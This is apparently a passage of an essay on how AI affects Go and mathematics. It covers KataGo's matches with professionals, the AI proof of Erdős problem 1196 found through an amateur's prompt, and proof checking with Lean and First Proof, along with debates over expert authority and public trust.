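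Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed in *go lives* (Lantz 2026), says top professionals now learn general principles more than exact sequences, and mostly don't apply what they learn from AI when playing one another. Morse himself uses KataGo to test theories. For example, he guesses that a different move would be worth half a point more, finds that it loses three points, and tries to work out why. In the past he might have had to go to Asia to find enough people who could answer such questions. But he also sees weaker players treating the program as an answer sheet, and says cheating with AI is very common online.

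The evidence on incomes is thin. Shin Jin-seo won more than one billion won (about $750,000) in prizes for four years running, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics* (2023). Star News Korea (2026) reported that the LG Cup, a major international tournament, paid 300 million won to its winner and 100 million to the runner-up in June 2026. Players below the very top earn much less. In Japan, the seventh-highest earner of 2024 made 13.4 million yen (about $90,000), according to the forum thread *Japanese pro earnings 2024*. These figures all come from after 2016, so they can't show whether AlphaGo changed players' incomes, though they do show that a game can remain prestigious while paying very few people well.

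People will still pay to see a human tested. In July 2026 two wealthy Korean fans sponsored three games between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo. He started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, and received 250 million won and a luxury car, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The result was remarkable because programs usually win about 90% of such games against professionals, but the match was far from even. KataGo had only twenty seconds a move and couldn't calculate during its opponent's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), while Shin Jin-seo had five hours for each game.

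Morse thinks that Shin Jin-seo calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that the program was better at judging which positions are good. This is one teacher's opinion, but it should worry mathematicians who expect, as Go players once did, that machines will do the calculating and leave judgement to people.

### Is mathematics a closed system?

KataGo could learn judgement because every game of Go ends with a winner. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks mathematics is similar to Go and chess. In a speech that Bessis quotes, he called it "a closed system" with rules and expected AI to become much better at it than people, perhaps within about ten years.

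The comparison troubled Bessis so much that it prompted his essay on the theorem economy. He replied that Go and chess have winners and losers, are finite, and let both players see the whole position. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that perfect strategies exist for such games. In principle, you could start from every finished position and work backwards, marking each earlier one as won, lost or drawn. Nobody has enough computing power to do this for chess or Go, but a definite answer exists. Mathematics has no opponent, and in his view people are still working out its rules. A reader of the essay added Kurt Gödel's theorem, which implies that no fixed list of axioms can settle every question, even about whole numbers.

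Hinton's description fits proving stated conjectures, where Lean's check of a proof serves as a final score. His ten-year estimate now looks too cautious for this kind of work. His description doesn't fit choosing definitions and conjectures because, as Klainerman objected, nobody knows how to score those choices. Morse's observation about judgement may therefore not apply to mathematical taste.

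Not all the differences between chess and mathematics favour mathematicians. Chess players could keep machines out of their contests, so the best human is still the world champion, and spectators don't mind that a phone could beat both players. Mathematics has no separate category for theorems proved by humans, so when a machine proves one first, nobody else can have priority. But a mathematician hasn't lost a match when a machine succeeds, and can use the result immediately.

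Mathematics has no final score, so nobody can show that it is finished, and Bessis wants people to stop talking about it as a trophy to be won. But the lack of a score also makes human achievement harder to display. Shin Jin-seo can point to an 11.5-point win, while someone who has found a much better definition has nothing comparable to show a newspaper.

Mathematicians' main advantage over chess players is that they can move to questions nobody has asked, including ones that AI's results suggest, whereas every game of chess starts from the same position. How much this protects their prestige depends on whether people remain better than AI at asking questions. New questions also take time to become famous enough that answering them impresses people.

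The biggest difference between these games and mathematics is what people pay for. Spectators pay to watch humans compete, so a stronger machine is no substitute for a player. A theorem is equally useful whoever proves it, so a university or government that mainly wants theorems has a reason to buy them from a machine, which chess sponsors never had. If mathematicians instead earned their living by performing for spectators, they would be entering a business in which, judging by Japanese Go, the seventh-best performer in the country earns about $90,000. The usefulness of theorems at least gives people a reason to support mathematics that doesn't depend on admiring mathematicians.

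Bessis rejects the forecast that mathematics will become like chess, a pastime for a few enthusiasts, because learning it changes how people understand the world. He points out that we still go to the gym even though industrial robots are far stronger than we are. This is a good reason for people to keep learning mathematics but a weaker reason to admire professional mathematicians, since most people who go to the gym don't think about weightlifting champions.

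### Has mathematics had its Move 37?

Mathematicians had compared AI results to Move 37 before November. According to Dahlgren, Jared Duker Lichtman called the first step of the AI proof of Erdős problem 1196 something of a Move 37. In August, Alberto would not yet apply the label to mathematics because people could still do many things in the field that AI struggled with. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yates suggested on BBC radio that this might be the Move 37 moment.

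The comparison conveys the shock of watching a machine do something experts wouldn't have thought of. Alpöge thought Claude's chain of theta lifts would astonish his colleagues, much as the fifth-line move astonished Go commentators. In both cases the machine also succeeded at the task specialists cared about most.

But every Go player could see Move 37, a single stone in a game of 211 moves, and professionals could discuss its purpose that same day. Number theorists are still working out what the Riemann proof does. AlphaGo chose its moves without help, while Alpöge steered Claude for months, so the proof is a less clear case of a machine beating people. Other players lost nothing to Move 37 and could try the idea in their next game. Number theorists can use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, but they have lost the problem many of them most wanted to solve.

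## Who counts as an expert when anyone can generate a proof

On a Monday afternoon in April 2026, Liam Price gave Erdős problem 1196 to ChatGPT, and a single prompt produced a proof that specialists had failed to find for sixty years. Price lived in southwest England, had never been to university, and knew nothing about the problem's history. He told Scientific American, for *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes".

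### Who solved problem 1196?

Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed the problem in 1966. It gives every primitive set a score, the sum of 1/(n log n) over each number n in the set, using the natural logarithm. The number 2 contributes about 0.72 and 3 about 0.30. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved in his doctoral thesis that no primitive set scores higher. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that a set containing only very large numbers can score at most slightly more than 1. Lichtman had proved an upper limit of about 1.399 for such sets but could not lower it further.

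GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof in about 80 minutes and spent another 30 writing it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price thought it looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. The two had started a small craze in late 2025 by giving randomly chosen Erdős problems to a free version of ChatGPT, and an AI researcher had bought them better subscriptions. Barreto realised this answer was special and alerted experts. He also used software from Math Inc. to certify the proof in Lean, as Castelvecchi reports.

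Lichtman found the raw output "actually quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao then shortened the proof. One version builds a sequence by starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by randomly chosen primes or powers of primes. Each number in the sequence divides all the later ones, so the sequence can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities that it contains each member therefore add up to at most 1. With the right rule for choosing the steps, the probability that the sequence contains a large number n is almost exactly 1/(n log n), which is what n contributes to the score.

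Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others wrote the resulting paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which uses the method to settle several other conjectures and to give a shorter proof of the theorem in Lichtman's thesis. They credit the first proof of problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro working alone, and say that the human authors produced and reviewed the final versions. Barreto, the undergraduate, and one other person independently found an exact formula for the chance of hitting each number.

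Price's own contribution is hard to describe as mathematical skill. Arb Research later ran the same model on the problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. Tao read the results quickly and reported in the discussion on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* that eight of the ten runs claimed a proof, each taking between 38 and 67 minutes. So almost anyone who pasted in the problem that spring would probably have had a proof within a couple of hours.

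Expertise may even have got in the way. In the same discussion, Lichtman said he had periodically asked contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help, with mixed results. But he had reduced the original question to a complicated optimization problem and was asking about that. Price didn't know about this reduction, so he gave the model the question as Erdős and his colleagues had stated it. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

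### Finding a proof and checking it

Until recently, someone who could find a proof of a hard theorem could nearly always check it, judge its importance and explain it too. For problem 1196, a model found the proof, a computer checked it, an undergraduate noticed that it mattered, and specialists explained it.

Non-specialists can't yet use AI to prove whatever they like. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test on 68 problems, chosen for interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open on Bloom's website. Five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Easier problems had presumably been solved already, some by people like Price. OpenAI did far better in October with a model that the public couldn't use, so what an amateur can prove depends partly on which models companies choose to sell.

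Checking a generated proof can be hard, even for the company that built the model. On February 14, 2026, OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems in the first round of First Proof. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Within a week OpenAI lowered the number to five, because the official commentary and outside mathematicians convinced its staff that their answer to the second problem was wrong. Several other attempts were still under review. In May, according to Castelvecchi, it was still unclear whether some of the submitted solutions were correct.

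Price and Barreto have ChatGPT check its own proofs for errors, repeating until it finds none. Many professionals now check their own papers the same way, but the models still miss errors and report some that don't exist.

Human experts don't always agree on a proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for AI proof-checkers built from the 39 answers in First Proof's second round. The researchers dropped one system, whose proofs were full of errors, and kept only the answers on which the referees agreed. The referees had disagreed on nearly half of the other systems' answers, which left 16. Some of those disagreements may have been slight, since the grades included a category for proofs that needed only minor revisions.

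Lean has made checking proofs much less dependent on experts. Neal McBurnett, who is not a mathematician, downloaded all the formalized proofs from OpenAI's October release and checked that they were internally consistent. "Not that I understood any of them," McBurnett said. He put his tools and results online so others could repeat the work. In February OpenAI needed specialists to find out whether its proofs were right, but by October a member of the public could check several hundred on his own.

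McBurnett's check didn't establish that the formal statements meant what the papers claimed. Tools such as *SafeVerify* can compare a Lean proof with a reference file that states the theorem, as volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis, but somebody has to write that file correctly. For problem 1196, the file has to define a primitive set and a sum, which a good undergraduate could check. The Unique Games Conjecture needs many more definitions, and a small mistake in one of them could make the theorem easy or meaningless, so a specialist should read the formal statement.

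### Judging importance and explaining

Models have been poor at showing which parts of their proofs matter. Tao complained on Bloom's website that AI-generated proofs, including this one, dwell on routine steps and don't stress the original ones. He also read the published summary of the model's reasoning and found that the function central to the proof never appears in it, so a reader of the summary would not have learned where this idea came from or that it was valuable.

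At first, experts disagreed about the value of the idea. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Lichtman calls it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's imaginary book in which God keeps the best proof of every theorem. Daniel Litt gave it much weaker praise. Tao called it a nice achievement but thought it was too early to judge its long-term significance. Within weeks the method had settled other conjectures, which was better evidence of its value than anyone's first impression.

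Such judgments require knowing what people have tried before. Barreto, though an undergraduate, knew enough to recognise that this answer was unusual. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers of First Proof, said the correct AI solutions he had seen in February had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". Lean can't detect such qualities, and an amateur probably couldn't either.

Explaining a proof is different from proving the result. In First Proof's third round, released on October 14, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the best system, ProofCouncil, passed nine of the ten problems on correctness but got full marks for exposition on only four submissions.

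AI can help with explanations when a knowledgeable person selects from its suggestions. Five remarks in the paper on primitive sets came from GPT, and the authors discarded several other suggestions. Without such a person, the results are less reliable. One user of Bloom's website asked ChatGPT to draw a poster about the theorem. Another reader, helped by a newer model, found several serious errors in the poster, including a mistake about how the random sequence moves. The first user corrected it, but most people who saw the poster could not have noticed the errors.

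In May, Tao wrote on his blog, What's new, that AI had made finding and verifying the proof extremely fast, but that turning it into a coherent account still needed expert attention. AI systems largely drafted the guides to the Riemann proof, but trained mathematicians still had to direct them.

### Must authors be able to give a talk?

In response to the flood of proofs, Tao proposes a rule of thumb that nobody should publish a result unless its authors show they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that gives proper credit. He adds that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if Lean has verified it.

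The rule would make the people who generate proofs do more of the work. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. First Proof's organisers finished their second round quickly by paying experts and bringing them to Harvard for two days, but Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, still called grading AI solutions a "painful, thankless task". Listening to a talk takes about an hour, and a few questions will usually expose a speaker who doesn't understand the argument. Authors would also have to find out where their ideas came from, which they can't learn from Lean.

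Price's result would pass, because Lichtman or Tao could give the talk. So amateurs can publish under the rule, but they need to find a specialist willing to help, which is easier for a famous problem than for an obscure one. An amateur with a correct proof in an unfashionable area might never find a specialist, and under Tao's rule the result would go unpublished for lack of interest.

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. Levent Alpöge says he hasn't mastered some of the theory in his proof, so a strict reading of the rule would keep the proof out of journals for now. Number theorists are already entitled to use the theorem and would gain nothing from a delay in publication. A delay could also postpone any Millennium Prize, but the Clay Mathematics Institute wants human understanding before it pays anyway.

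An author who can answer experts' questions for an hour has learned the mathematics, even if it took weeks of coaching by ChatGPT, so preparing for the talk with a model doesn't seem a serious objection. A stronger objection is that mathematicians with established reputations would presumably decide whether a talk is good enough, and they may be more patient with a colleague than with a stranger who has no degree.

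The rule works better for deciding what journals should print than for deciding what counts as known. A checked theorem is useful before anyone can lecture on it. Tao's own list of new projects includes a registry of formalized proofs and a journal that publishes peer-reviewed videos of research talks. Unexplained proofs could go into a registry, and journals could approve only results that somebody understands.

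### On whose word does the public rely?

Newspaper readers can't judge a research talk, and a successful Lean check doesn't show whether a theorem matters. They therefore depend on journalists, who rely on a few mathematicians. Between February and May 2026, Quanta Magazine quoted Tao and Litt on AI's progress, and Scientific American quoted Tao and Lichtman on Price's proof. Nature's feature quoted all three, and Scientific American's article on First Proof quoted Litt. These are only four articles, but Tao and Litt each appear in three of them.

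Reporters have good reasons for this, since few mathematicians know both the relevant mathematics and the AI systems, and fewer still can explain them to outsiders. But the people who know a result best are often involved in it. Lichtman was judging a solution to a problem he had worked on. Barreto said he would soon join OpenAI, and his coauthor Boris Alexeev gives OpenAI as his affiliation. For the unit distance conjecture, Physics World took its most enthusiastic quotation from OpenAI's announcement, in which the number theorist Arul Shankar credited AI models with "original ingenious ideas". Shankar may well be right, but OpenAI chose which mathematicians to quote.

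Tao has more influence than anyone else. An anonymous researcher told Coda Story that "the social pressure to agree with Terry Tao is really strong". Bumiller's New York Times profile, *Why One of the World's Greatest Mathematicians Is on a 'War Footing'* (2026), reports that he has accepted being the field's unofficial spokesman and is doing very little mathematics. When he spoke at Harvard in November, the audience fell silent as if for a rock star, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

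Michael Harris told Phys.org that letting the same person always speak for mathematics was a problem, and pointed out that Tao had recently endorsed OpenAI. Tao has also sharply criticised the AI industry, so it would be unfair to treat him as its representative. He seems to share some of Harris's concern. When Coda Story asked Tao for an interview, his university referred the reporter to an online document that his Claude assistant maintains. It gives his view that his influence on the discussion "should diminish as the rest of the community steps up".

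Wide consultation is difficult to arrange in an emergency. The Fields medallists wrote their September declaration after about a week of discussion among themselves. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao regrets that they had no time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had done. Thousands of people later endorsed the text, so the medallists weren't speaking only for themselves, but the endorsers could only sign what 25 people had already written.

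The medallists' authority comes mainly from theorems they proved when doing so was good evidence of exceptional ability. People will keep listening to them for decades. But a mathematician who starts now may never have the chance to earn public authority that way, even if they become just as good at judging what matters.

Surveys suggest that the public trusts scientists, with some reservations. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede et al., 2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 2022 and 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought they were honest.

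People say they are warier of AI. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Both surveys took place before AI solved any famous mathematical problem, and neither included questions about mathematicians in particular. If the pattern holds for mathematicians, people will readily believe that Tao or Litt can recognise an important theorem, but they may be less sure about a mathematician paid by the company that announced it.
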